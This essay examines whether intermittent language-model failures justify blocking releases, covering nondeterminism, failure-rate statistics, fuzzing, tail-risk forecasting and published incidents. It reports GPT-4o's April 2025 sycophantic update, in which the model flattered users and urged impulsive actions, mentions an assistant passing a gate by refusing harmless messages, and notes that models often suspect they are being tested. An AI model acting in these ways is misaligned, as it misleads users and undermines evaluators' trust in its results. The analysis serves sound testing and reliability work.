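Maiorano's gate stopped two builds with poor evidence coverage. Because it used thresholds, this result is evidence for blocking releases in general, but not for blocking one over a single failure.

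Treating a model failure like a failed unit test requires six premises:

1. The same input gives the same result.
2. Someone has specified the right result.
3. The failure comes from the change under test.
4. The team can repair the fault without breaking other behaviour.
5. The tests stay informative after people have worked to pass them.
6. Passing every test is attainable and desirable.

The fuzzed message from the sample log record can test all six: "Lamp from ordr 4417 came in peices, can I get my mony back?" The assistant looks up order 4417 in 19 of 20 runs, but in the other run it looks up order 4471, which belongs to another customer.

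### The same input gives the same result

The shop runs its assistant at temperature 0.7, so random sampling alone can explain the occasional wrong number. But replies also vary at temperature zero.

The underlying cause is rounding, which makes a sum depend on the order of its additions. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. When a language model generates text, this order typically doesn't depend on which GPU core finishes first. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, therefore rejects the common explanation that the order varies because cores finish unpredictably. Repeating the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU gave identical results.

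The size of the batch changes the order in which numbers are added. When many requests run together, each core has enough work to calculate whole sums by itself. With few requests, some cores would be idle, so the software may split one long sum among several cores and then add the partial results, which changes the rounding. The engine would repeat its output if it received exactly the same set of requests, but customers can't control what other customers send.

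Thinking Machines Lab asked a large Qwen model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different replies. All 1,000 began with the same 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". Both are correct, so a reply can change without getting worse.

The solution is to rewrite the kernels, the small programs that run on the GPU, so that they add each request's numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With these batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 replies were identical.

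Rounding can also change whether an answer is right. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Detent*, gave two models 1,319 school mathematics problems at three levels of server load, with random sampling off:

| Model | Wording changed | Final answer changed | Accuracy at the three loads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 790 problems | 33 problems | 93.7%, 93.9%, 94.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 484 problems | 16 problems | 94.7%, 94.9%, 94.6% |

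A gate that treated every problem as a unit test could block a release because the server was busier than the day before, even though the extra load would hardly change overall accuracy.

### The cost of batch invariance

The engines' built-in deterministic modes are slow. Xin and colleagues found that SGLang's took 1.59 to 6.34 times as long per token as normal operation, depending on the workload, and vLLM's took 2.83 to 10.3 times as long. Some of the runs were overloaded, with queues that kept growing. Deterministic modes can also slow down requests that don't need determinism. *LLM-42* (2026) describes a test in which ten ordinary requests shared an engine with one that required determinism, and throughput for the whole batch fell by 56%.

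Newer methods slow inference much less. *BlockLock* (2026) keeps the batch shape fixed instead of changing the arithmetic, and this added 5.4–6.9% to vLLM's latency. Xin and colleagues' system, Detent, keeps most of the fast kernels but fixes in advance which ones to use, a choice the engine normally makes according to the batch. It took 4–17% longer than normal operation.

Even the slow modes run fast enough for a release gate. In Thinking Machines Lab's test, 1,000 short replies took 26 seconds normally and 42–55 seconds with unoptimised batch-invariant kernels. The narrow guarantee is a bigger limitation than speed. Detent's outputs match only within one deployment and one set of fixed choices, so a new engine version or a different number of GPUs can change them.

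A company that rents its model usually can't switch on such a mode, and sometimes can't even set the temperature. According to Anthropic's *Migration guide*, Claude Opus 4.7 and later models reject any temperature other than the default, and a temperature of zero "never guaranteed identical outputs" on earlier models. A thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *GPT-5 models*, quotes an error message showing a similar restriction.

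Suppose the shop runs its own engine and tests the lamp message with sampling off and batch invariance on. The test will probably pass every time, because the right order number is far more probable than the wrong one. But it no longer tests what customers receive, because their replies use a temperature of 0.7 and will still give the wrong order in one run out of twenty. The shop could turn off sampling for customers too, which would probably fix the error for this message. For another misspelling, though, the wrong number may be the most probable one, and then everyone who types that message will get the wrong order.

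A better use of determinism is to keep sampling but fix the random seeds. Xin and colleagues replayed 512 sampled answers from each of three models in different batches, and every answer matched exactly. An engineer could use fixed seeds to replay the run that chose 4471 as often as necessary. They are much less useful for comparing builds. Editing the prompt shifts the probabilities, so the old seed may give a good reply even if the failure rate is still 5%.

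### Someone has specified the right result

This premise holds for the lamp message. The assistant should look up order 4417, and a program can read the number from the tool call.

Treating a model failure like a failed unit test often does not work for prose. *Comparative Analysis of Agent Evaluation Frameworks* (2026) tested evaluation methods for agents that analyse business data. One tool, Agenta, compared strings and gave the same verdict on every run, but its verdicts were not meaningful for open-ended answers because a good answer may not contain the expected text.

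Correct behaviour is easier to specify for agents than for chat because agents take actions that can be checked. *AgenTest* (2026) derives tests from business rules. In its basic tests of an agent running on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 492 of 579 checks (85%) were fixed rules about which tools the agent called and what state it left behind. The shop can likewise check which order the assistant refunded without judging the quality of its reply. The rules also need checking, since at least 26 of the 551 specifications in the AgenTest study were incorrect.

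Exact checks can also cover some of the text. *How to Dogfood Your AI Chat Agent* (2026) describes a program that extracts the numbers from a reply to a question such as "How many simulations have I run?" and compares them with the database. The check is meant to catch both invented figures and evasive answers.

A supporter of blocking could reply that teams should write down the right result for every test and drop the tests where they can't. This would make the gate reliable, but the gate would no longer check whether a reply is helpful or an explanation makes sense. Those checks need a judge model or a person, and either can make mistakes.

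### The failure comes from the change under test

If the shop's old and new builds both fail the lamp test 5% of the time and each runs it once, the old build will pass and the new one will fail in nearly one comparison out of twenty. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the failure rate from 1% to 5%, the shop would need around 300 runs of each build.

The supplier may also have changed the model. *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?* (Ma, Yang and Kästner, 2023) examines this problem using OpenAI's GPT-3.5 models to detect toxic comments. Developers who requested `gpt-3.5-turbo` received the March 2023 version at first and the June version later, without changing their code. On one set of comments, the simplest prompt's accuracy fell from 76.7% to 67.1%, while the accuracy of a prompt with two examples rose from 73.3% to 77.4%. A team that chose the more accurate of these prompts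 in March would have had the less accurate one after the model changed.

Requesting a dated version prevents silent updates only until the provider shuts that version down. OpenAI's documentation lists a shutdown date of April 1, 2027 for the version of GPT-5.1 dated November 13, 2025. Switching models can change several things at once. According to OpenAI's changelog for November 2026, GPT-6.2 changed how one of its interfaces handles the developer's instructions. According to Anthropic's guide, Claude Opus 5 reasons before answering by default, and this reasoning counts towards the caller's limit on output tokens. If the shop moved to Opus 5 from a model that did not reason first and kept its 300-token limit, replies might stop early even with the same prompt.

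The judge is another possible cause, though it may be less erratic than people expect. In the comparison of evaluation frameworks, 35 of 36 configurations gave verdicts consistent enough to meet the researchers' stability threshold. Consistent verdicts can still be wrong, and the researchers put more weight on the overall pattern across many cases than on any individual verdict.

A control run addresses most of these problems. The team reruns the old build alongside the new one, with the same model version, judge and prompts. If both fail at about the same rate, the team's latest change probably isn't responsible for the failures.

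Customers suffer from a bad reply whoever caused it, but blocking a release keeps the old build in use. If that build also looks up the wrong order in one run out of twenty, blocking the new one doesn't protect customers from the fault, and it delays the new build's other fixes. The shop should fix the fault and may need to take the refund feature offline in the meantime, but blocking the release does neither.

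### The team can repair the fault without breaking other behaviour

A programmer who corrects the tax function can usually find the other code that calls it. The effects of a prompt edit are harder to trace, because the new instruction is part of the model's input for every message. Retraining changes the model's weights, which can affect any reply.

Ma and colleagues measured how accuracy changes when a supplier retrains a model. They compared five models that OpenAI released between March 2022 and September 2023, using four prompts and two datasets, and treated each pair of models as a possible update. Accuracy fell in 47 of the 80 combinations of update, prompt and dataset. One update raised average accuracy by about 12 percentage points on general comments but lowered it by about 17 points on GitHub discussions.

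Across all updates, 10.9% of individual predictions went from right to wrong. Even when overall accuracy rose, at least one previously correct answer became wrong in 87.9% of cases. Most of these regressions were not just random variation, since the model gave the same answer in all 20 sampled runs for 63.8% of them.

These models are long out of date, and a supplier's general update is not a targeted repair, but there are more recent signs of the same difficulty. In its guide, Anthropic advises developers who move to Opus 5 to delete instructions to double-check work, because the new model already does this and the instruction makes it check too much. In Maiorano's Readiness Harness study, one prompt improved the routing of IT tickets but led to more rule violations.

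Code repairs can break things too, which is why regression tests exist. The difference is one of degree, but if one failure is enough to block a release and repairing one prompt regularly breaks another, the team may never get a clean run. Ma and colleagues conclude that treating each item as a regression test is intractable. They recommend testing meaningful groups of inputs, called slices, and reporting a regression when a slice's score changes beyond a threshold. An overall average could hide such a change. On the GitHub data, 90% of the regressions affected toxic discussions, which made up only 42.5% of the set.

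For the lamp message, the shop could add "Copy the order number exactly" to its instructions. That might help, but it might also stop the assistant from asking about numbers that look mistyped. A safer repair is a few lines of code that reject any lookup of an order that doesn't belong to the logged-in customer. The code doesn't change the model's other behaviour, and it prevents the serious harm even if the model still outputs 4471.

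### The tests stay informative after people have worked to pass them

Programmers write code to pass unit tests, and this usually does no harm because a reviewer would notice, for example, a tax function that returned 120 only when the input was 100. Nobody can inspect a model's weights in the same way to see whether the model has learned to read order numbers or just to handle one familiar message.

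A team can overfit to its tests without training anything. Suppose the shop edits its prompt, sends the lamp message 20 times, and repeats this until all 20 replies are right. Even if no edit changes the 5% failure rate, each attempt has a 36% chance of success (0.95²⁰), so the shop will declare the fault repaired after fewer than three attempts on average.

Maiorano warns that test questions can become stale and miss new behaviour, or that people can write them to match replies they already know to be good, which hides real regressions. To counter both problems, the team behind the marketing assistant added questions from its own use of the product and from builds that the gate had held or rolled back. It is hard to tell how well this worked, because the gate stopped nothing after the first two runs.

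Fuzzing is an easier remedy. The shop can use the original refund message as a seed prompt, generate variants with new misspellings and order numbers for every release, and run both the old and new builds on them. A prompt edit that only helped with order 4417 would then show little benefit. The shop should also keep testing the original message, but only to check whether the known fault has returned, not to estimate how well the assistant reads order numbers.

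### Passing every test is attainable and desirable

Suppose the shop has 200 prompts, of which 190 fail in one run out of 1,000 and ten fail as often as the lamp message. If the gate runs each prompt once and blocks on any failure, the chance that the build passes is

0.999¹⁹⁰ × 0.95¹⁰ = 0.827 × 0.599 = 49.5%

If somebody deletes the ten hard prompts, the chance of passing rises to 83%, but the assistant hasn't changed and the gate has lost its most useful tests. A team can get much the same result by leaving difficult prompts out from the start. This can happen without dishonesty, because under deadline pressure a test that often blocks the release for no clear reason looks broken.

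An assistant can also pass by refusing needlessly. If it answers every misspelled message with "Please contact support", it never looks up the wrong order, so it always passes the order-number test. The gate can detect this only if it also measures refusals of harmless messages.

The best reply is that some failures are never acceptable, such as showing one customer's order to another. That is a good reason to aim for zero such failures in use, and the ownership check prevents them much more reliably than repeated testing of the model does. The model may still choose the wrong order number in one run out of twenty. If the check rejects the lookup and the assistant tries again, both attempts will fail in about one run out of 400, and the customer can then go to a human agent. The 5% failure rate then mainly adds cost and delay, some of which the shop can reasonably tolerate.

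### Ways to handle an intermittent failure

The table compares ways to handle the lamp test and gives the chance that each would let the build through. The last column shows what would happen if the failure became much more common.

| Option | Passes if the test fails 1 run in 20 | Passes if the test fails 1 run in 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Block if a single run fails | 95% | 50% |
| Block if any of 20 runs fails | 36% | Almost never |
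| Rerun up to twice and accept any success | 99.99% | 87.5% |
| Allow at most 10 failures in 100 runs | 98.9% | Almost never |
| Quarantine the test | Always | Always |
| Record a known fault, with no limit | Always | Always |

Blocking a release after one test run is little better than chance when the fault appears in only 5% of runs. The test will usually miss the fault, and if it does block the release, the next attempt will probably pass. Running the test 20 times finds the fault more often, but the faulty build still passes all 20 runs more than a third of the time.

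Rerunning until the test passes is the worst response to a model failure, because it makes even a fault that occurs half the time look acceptable. AEVAL grades the first attempt and records any self-correction separately. It describes the earlier results as "self-fulfilling 100% pass signals".

Reruns can measure a failure rate if the team counts every result. They can also confirm faults in serving software, where the same conditions often produce the same failure. GRIEF requires a suspected cache fault to recur in at least two thirds of the reruns. But applying that rule to the lamp message would be a mistake, because with three reruns it would discard a real failure 99.3% of the time.

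**Quarantining** a test means it still runs but can't block a release. This makes sense for a few days while someone finds out whether the test or the assistant is at fault. The quarantine needs a deadline and a named person responsible, because without them the test is hardly different from a deleted one.

**A limit on the failure rate** suits failures that the team can tolerate at some level. Measuring the rate takes many runs, and the team has to base the limit on the harm the failure does. If the team sets it slightly above the current rate instead, the gate will catch increases but accept the existing fault indefinitely.

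A team that releases a model with a known fault should record the fault's measured rate, the harm it causes, the person who accepted it and the date for reviewing it, so that others can check the decision. The record doesn't stop the fault from getting worse, so the team should also set a maximum rate for the fault.

For the lamp message, the shop should first add the ownership check, and it should not let the assistant look up orders until that check exists. It can then record the model's 5% failure rate as a known fault and set a limit of 10 failures in 100 runs. A release that raised the failure rate to 20% would meet that limit less than 1% of the time.

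### What teams test in practice

Most agent projects test their ordinary code, but far fewer test how the model behaves under attack. Dai, Openja and colleagues (2026) examined 157 open-source agent projects, each with at least 100 GitHub stars, in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps*.

| Type of test | Projects that have it |
|---|---|
| Conventional tests | 137 (87.3%) |
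| Tests aimed at security or safety | 95 (60.5%) |
| Evaluations, benchmarks or red-team-style tests | 78 (49.7%) |
| Prompt injection, jailbreak or other explicitly adversarial tests | 8 (5.1%) |

Prompt injection is an attack that hides instructions in text the agent reads, such as a web page. Dai and colleagues found no tests for prompt injection in 97.8% of the projects they considered exposed to untrusted text.

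Many of the security tests check exact boundaries. The project browser-use, whose agent controls a web browser, tests that the agent can't open forbidden sites and that the software removes password fields from a page before the model receives it. Google's Gemini CLI, a coding agent, also evaluates whether the model chooses the expected tools over several steps.

So developers mostly test the parts where the unit-test premises hold. That may be sensible, or it may just be easier. The study doesn't show which, because it recorded the tests in the repositories but not whether they worked or could block a release. Companies may also have tests that don't appear in open-source code.

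Test tools may encourage teams to treat model failures like failed unit tests. Bhardwaj noted in March 2026 that popular evaluation frameworks such as DeepEval and Promptfoo lacked statistical verdicts that allow for random variation. The criticism is important, although Bhardwaj's own AgentAssay competes with these frameworks. A team that uses a plain pass or fail for each prompt is treating model failures like failed unit tests, perhaps without having discussed whether it should.

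### Checks that deserve unit-test treatment

The six premises hold best for the code around the model. A test of that code either doesn't need a model or can use a saved or made-up model output, which removes the randomness.

| Check | Test that should always pass |
|---|---|
| Request validation | The server rejects a broken schema and keeps running |
| Chat template | Fixed messages, including an empty one, produce exactly the expected tokens |
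| Output parser | The parser gives the specified result for a saved reply with an unusual tool label |
| Permissions | The code rejects an invented request to look up another customer's order |
| Release gate | Invented metrics produce the correct decision to release, hold or roll back |

Replays of saved crashes belong in this group too, as do tests of the code that carries information between conversation turns. In Maiorano's assistant, that code was deterministic, and according to the paper, any score below 100% would indicate a fault in the system's design rather than chance. Yet the gate's threshold was 90%, when a single failure should have been enough to block the release.

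Dai and colleagues recommend that each powerful action have a test that fails if someone removes the action's safeguard. The shop can try out its permissions test by deleting the ownership check from a test copy of its code. If the permissions test still passes, it isn't testing the safeguard.

Tests that send prompts to the live model should usually count toward a failure rate, even when the check on each reply is exact. But a single confirmed failure that does severe harm, such as revealing a customer's address, should stop the release even if the team can't reproduce it. A clean rerun is not a good reason to lift the block, because a leak that occurs in one run out of twenty usually won't appear in the next. The team has to find out how the address reached the model and close that route in code.

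## What a passed gate says about behaviour in use

Suppose the shop sends 1,000 prompts to a new build and gets 1,000 good replies. The measured failure rate is zero, but the true rate may not be. If each reply fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that n replies are all good is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible after a clean run, a tester can set this chance to 5%:

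(1 − p)^n = 0.05

For small p, the solution is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost −3. After 1,000 clean tests, the shop can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most 0.3%. With a million daily requests, the service could still give up to 3,000 bad replies a day.

| Tests without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Bad replies per million requests |
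|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 10 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

This service would need to run three days' worth of traffic as tests, without a single failure, to show that it averages at most one bad reply a day. Most gates tolerate some failures, which raises the upper bound on the rate of bad replies. With 10 bad replies in 1,000 tests, that bound is about 1.7%, or 17,000 bad replies a day.

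Even these bounds depend on conditions that gates rarely meet. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) lists several, including an accurate oracle, independent tests and an unchanged system. If the oracle catches only half of the bad replies, the bound doubles to 6/n, and if it can't recognise some kind of failure, a clean run gives no information about that kind. A team that reached its clean run by repairing the prompts that failed needs new prompts before it can use the formula. The hardest condition for a fuzzing team to meet is that the tests resemble real use.

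### Why fuzzed prompts do not represent use

Reliability engineers call the mix of requests that a system receives in use its operational profile. If P(x) is the share of request x in that mix and f(x) is the probability that the system fails on it, the failure rate in use is

F = Σ_x P(x) f(x)

The same assistant can therefore be reliable for one shop and unreliable for another whose customers ask different things. Zhao cites an old study of nine IBM software products to show why frequency matters. About a third of the faults observed in the study each caused a failure roughly once in 5,000 years of use. Repairing a hundred such faults prevents 0.02 failures a year, while repairing one fault that causes a failure every five years prevents 0.2.

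*Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability* (Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues, 1998) distinguishes "debug testing", which looks for failures, from "operational testing", which sends each kind of input as often as users would and waits for failures to appear. According to the paper, debug testing gives no "technically defensible assessment" of how reliable the repaired software is, though it may still improve the software more. In the paper's mathematical models, each approach produced the more reliable program in some cases, and debug testing could do worse when it mostly found faults that users would rarely encounter.

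Fuzzing is debug testing. Suppose the shop's fuzzer sends 1,000 messages, most of them damaged in some way, while most real customers write clearly:

| Kind of message | Share of real use | Tests | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 80% | 100 | 0 |
| Misspelled | 19% | 600 | 12 (2%) |
| Badly garbled | 1% | 300 | 30 (10%) |

The fuzzer's failure rate is 42 in 1,000, or 4.2%, but 90% of its tests used kinds of message that make up only 20% of real traffic. Weighting each kind by its share of real use gives 0.19 × 2% + 0.01 × 10% = 0.48%. This correction is legitimate, but the shop tested only 100 clear messages, so the true failure rate for that kind could be as high as 3%, which alone would add 2.4 percentage points to the total.

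It is reasonable to expect a build that handles garbled messages to handle correctly spelled ones, but real requests can be difficult in ways that the fuzzer never tries. A customer may return to a conversation after two hours, or ask about three orders in one message. Reweighting can't correct for a kind of request that is missing from the tests.

It also requires knowing the real mix. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) describes a way to estimate the mix from a usage log, give each share as an interval that narrows as the log grows, and carry that uncertainty into the final reliability claim. Many researchers don't have such a log. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) used benchmark datasets as a stand-in for real use and weighted them by size, so its results illustrate the method more than they predict any service's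 failure rate. Zhao's proposals for language models are a research plan that nobody has yet validated as a whole.

*Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile* (Bishop, 2002) shows how to adjust a conventional program's reliability bound when the mix of inputs changes, based on how often each part of the code runs. This could help with the software that serves the model, but it is much less useful for the model itself, which runs largely the same code whatever the customer writes.

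The model may also distinguish a test from real use. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that models often suspect they are being tested.

### Estimating what a fuzzer has not found

Some methods try to get more out of a test run than a count of failures. Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, borrowed one from ecology. An ecologist who collects insects in a rainforest will miss some species, but the number of species caught exactly once indicates how many remain. If f₁ is the number of species seen once among n insects, the chance that the next insect belongs to a new species is about

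U = f₁ / n

This is the Good-Turing estimate. In fuzzing, each input corresponds to an insect, and a "species" can be a path through the program or a distinct crash. Suppose a fuzzer has sent 100,000 requests to the shop's server, and 20 paths appeared exactly once. The next request then has about a 0.02% chance of showing something new. That includes any crash nobody has seen, so the chance of a new crash is no higher.

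Böhme tested such estimates on six open-source programs, over 8.2 months of fuzzing in total, and found them reasonably accurate. Later work found errors in both directions. Many fuzzers learn from earlier inputs, so they become more likely to find a particular fault as they run. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) found in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* that the older estimates substantially understate the remaining risk for these fuzzers. An engineer who relied on those estimates might stop a run that should have gone on orders of magnitude longer.

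Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, found the opposite error when one input can reach many new pieces of code at once. In their example, the hundredth input enters a long, rarely used part of a program. The number of pieces seen once jumps from 4 to 1,021, and the estimate becomes 10.21, which is impossible for a probability. They instead count the inputs that reached at least one such piece, which gives 3 in 100. On eight real programs, the median error of this method was a fifth of the Good-Turing error. Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing*, have published a plan to test a related proposal, which is to trust estimates of reachable code only after the number of pieces seen exactly once equals the number seen exactly twice.

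Even a perfect estimate of this kind would describe the fuzzer's next input, not the next customer's message. The shop could learn more about its customers by applying the same formula to a log of real requests. If 40 of 10,000 messages are each the only one of their kind, about 0.4% of future messages will be of a kind not in the log. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) develops this idea for sensing devices and also counts situations that have some examples but too few. The shop's figure would depend on how finely it sorted the messages into kinds, and would not show whether the assistant handles the new kinds badly.

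### Forecasting rare replies

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate the risk from failures that never appeared in testing. Every prompt has some probability of producing a given bad reply, and testers can often measure that probability even when it is tiny, by asking the model how probable it considers a specific text. The method works as follows:

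1. Measure the probability p of the bad reply for every prompt in the test set.
2. Convert each probability to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which spreads out the small values.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit the line ln S = aψ + b, where S is the share of prompts that score above ψ.
4. Extend the line to S = 1/n to forecast the worst prompt among n requests, and convert its score back to a probability.

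Suppose the line passes through a probability of 0.01% for the worst prompt in 100 and 0.1% for the worst in 1,000. The forecasts are then:

| Number of requests | Chance of a bad reply to the worst prompt |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.56% |
| 100,000 | 2.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 5.4% |

A test of 1,000 prompts with one reply each would probably have shown no failures at all.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using Claude models that are now old. When they forecast the worst of 90,000 prompts from 900, 86% of the forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sizes they tried, 72% did, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so some misses must have been very large. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time. The test and deployment prompts came from the same source, and the experiments covered at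 most a thousandfold increase in scale, whereas a large service may receive billions of requests.

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, found a less favourable result with "toxic"-labelled prompts that real users had sent to chatbots. Their forecasts of the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word were too low for all eleven open-weight models they tested. In one example they chose to illustrate a large error, the forecast was too low by a factor of about 60 (1.8 orders of magnitude).

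Schwarzer and Niekum explain that a line fitted to common prompts can't predict a rare kind that follows a different pattern. In one of their experiments, optimised attack prompts made up 0.32% of the whole set. A random test set of 44 prompts has an 87% chance of containing none of them, while a deployment of 891 has a 94% chance of containing at least one. A small test can therefore miss prompts that turn up in use, even when both draw on the same mix. Their remedy, available only to someone who can train the model, is to train it until its worst replies fit the forecast better. On the toxic prompts, a mild version reduced the squared error by a factor of about three.

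*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) measures how often rare replies occur instead of extrapolating. It alters the model's internal activity to create an unsafe version that gives harmful replies more often, then samples from that version. To correct for the difference, it counts a harmful reply that the unsafe version produces 1,000 times as often as the original as one thousandth. With 500 samples, the method can estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. But each estimate covers only a given prompt, so a team still has to find the dangerous prompts.

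None of these methods would have helped much with the incidents below, because somebody has to define a failure before anyone can forecast it.

### GPT-4o in April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a ChatGPT update that made GPT-4o sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on April 25, 2025, and began a full rollback three days later.

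Before the release, OpenAI tested the model's mathematics, coding, chat performance and personality, and ran safety evaluations. It also gave the update to a small group of users in an A/B test, which compares two versions on real traffic. The offline results generally looked good, and the users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version, but some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI chose to follow its metrics over these impressions and released the update.

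No evaluation in the release process measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk for some time. The A/B test used realistic inputs, but it had the wrong oracle for detecting sycophancy because it relied partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update's training had used a new reward based on the same kind of ratings, which OpenAI acknowledges can favour agreeable replies. A model that had learned to please users could therefore be expected to do well in the A/B test.

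Fuzzing with general checks would have missed the problem, because flattering replies can be fluent, complete and correctly formatted. Testing a metamorphic relation might have caught it. For example, a tester could submit the same weak business plan twice, once as the user's own and once as a stranger's, and flag the model if it judged the user's version much more favourably. But somebody at OpenAI would have had to decide in advance that flattery mattered enough to test.

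OpenAI then added sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to treating hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as reasons to block a launch. Its blocking evaluations had previously focused mostly on harm by malicious users. It will now block a release because of indirect measurements or testers' impressions, even when the A/B results look good. This gives human judgment more weight relative to the metrics, but some releases will be wrongly blocked when testers merely dislike a change in style. OpenAI also planned an optional "alpha" phase for users who want to give feedback before a launch.

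### Claude's servers in August and September 2025

Three bugs degraded Claude's answers in 2025. One sent some requests to the wrong type of server, another put stray Thai or Chinese characters into English replies, and the third sometimes discarded the most probable token. According to Anthropic, about 30% of people using its coding tool, Claude Code, had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. Follow-up messages usually went to the same server, so some users had a much worse experience than the average user.

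Anthropic's benchmarks and spot checks missed all three bugs. Suppose, for illustration, that a misrouted request is 10 percentage points less likely to get a good answer, and that a model scores 80% on a benchmark of 1,000 questions, which gives a standard error of about 1.3 points. The routing bug affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, which would lower the average score by 0.08 points. In the worst hour it affected 16%, which would lower the score by 1.6 points, and even that drop could be mistaken for sampling error.

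The bugs differed in how easily fuzzing could have found them:

| Bug | Could fuzzing before release have found it? |
|---|---|
| Wrong servers | Hardly, because the fault was in the live routing and grew after a later change to how Anthropic spread traffic |
| Stray characters | Probably, with a character check on enough ordinary prompts sent to servers with the new configuration |
| Lost token | Possibly, by varying the batch size and comparing the fast selection method with an exact one |

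The 3/n rule also gives the number of prompts a test needs. If one reply in 10,000 contained a stray character, a tester would need about 30,000 prompts for a 95% chance of seeing one. The lost-token bug would have been hard to isolate even with the right test, because the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. Anthropic could not reproduce that bug on Sonnet 4 and rolled the change back there as a precaution.

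Users did much of the detection. In its public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic credits detailed community reports with helping to isolate the bugs. The routing bug began on August 5, and Anthropic deployed the fix on September 4. Privacy controls slowed the investigation by limiting engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback. Besides adding the character test, Anthropic developed evaluations that better distinguish a working system from a broken one, and said it would run evaluations continuously on its live systems.

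### Claude Code in March and April 2026

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces another series of complaints to three changes in the product around the model. Each change passed a check in a different way.

On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium because long periods of reasoning could make the program appear frozen. Its tests had correctly shown slightly lower intelligence and much less delay on most tasks. Users did not accept that tradeoff, and Anthropic restored the old setting on April 7. No fuzzer could have helped, because the company and its users disagreed about how much quality to give up for a faster reply.

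On March 26, a change intended to save computation introduced a bug. The program was supposed to delete the model's old reasoning once if a session had been idle for more than an hour. Instead, it deleted reasoning again on every later turn, which made Claude seem forgetful and repetitive. Human and automated code review, unit tests, end-to-end tests and employees' own use of the product all missed the bug. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause and fixed the bug on April 10.

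A fuzzer that only changes the wording of prompts would have missed this bug too. One that varies the timing of events, as GRIEF does, could have found it by simulating an hour's pause followed by several messages. It could have checked exactly whether the next request after the first deletion still contained the new reasoning. Since the bug was in ordinary code, a single failure of this check would have been a good reason to block the release.

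The third change, released on April 16, was a line in the system prompt that told Claude to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and most final answers to 100. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no regression. During the investigation, Anthropic removed lines one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. A drop on one evaluation out of several might be partly chance, but that is less likely because it appeared in both models. Anthropic removed the instruction on April 20.

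A fuzzer looks for individual bad replies and probably would not have detected a small decline in coding quality. A paired comparison could have, given enough tasks. If the new instruction changed the result on one task in ten and lowered the overall score by 3 percentage points, the team would need roughly 700 tasks for an 80% chance of detecting the drop. Those tasks would also have to be of the kind that the instruction harms, which the original evaluations apparently did not include.

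Anthropic now plans to run broad evaluations on each model for every change to this prompt. It will release changes that might lower intelligence gradually, with "soak periods" in which a change runs for a while before it reaches more users. More employees will also use exactly the version that customers receive. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints*, Anthropic's own testing missed the faults partly because employees used different builds.

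### What published incidents leave out

These cases show that a release can pass serious checks and still be worse for users, but not how often this happens. A company has a reason to explain a failure that thousands of users have noticed, but little reason to announce that a gate stopped a bad build. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that it does not usually share so much technical detail. OpenAI mentions five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year but does not say how many candidates its checks rejected. Without such numbers, nobody can calculate what share of bad builds the gates caught.

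The record also leaves out failures that no one recognised. A model that gives slightly worse advice in Odia, or fails one business's customers once a week, may never attract enough complaints for an investigation. Published incidents therefore overrepresent visible failures at large companies. They could make gates look worse than they are, because they omit the gates' successes, or better, because they omit small failures that the gates missed.

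The explanations come from the companies responsible, which know the most about the causes but also have reputations to protect. InfoQ quotes a commenter who suspected that Anthropic deleted old reasoning mainly to save money and used reducing delay as the excuse. The published evidence does not settle that question, but it is more reliable on what the faults were, because the companies gave dates and mechanisms that users could compare with their own experience.

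A company could provide better evidence by publishing how many builds its gate blocked and what reviewers later found wrong with them. It could also plant known faults in some test builds, mix these with sound builds, and report how many of each the gate stopped.

### Replay, canary releases and monitoring

Fuzzing can't reproduce the real mix of requests, but three other methods use real requests directly:

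| Method | Requests | Who receives a bad reply | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | Real, from the past | Nobody | Recorded customers can't react to new replies |
| Canary release | Real and current | A small share of customers | Rare or slow faults may not appear in time |
| Production monitoring | Real and current | Any customer | It finds faults only after release |

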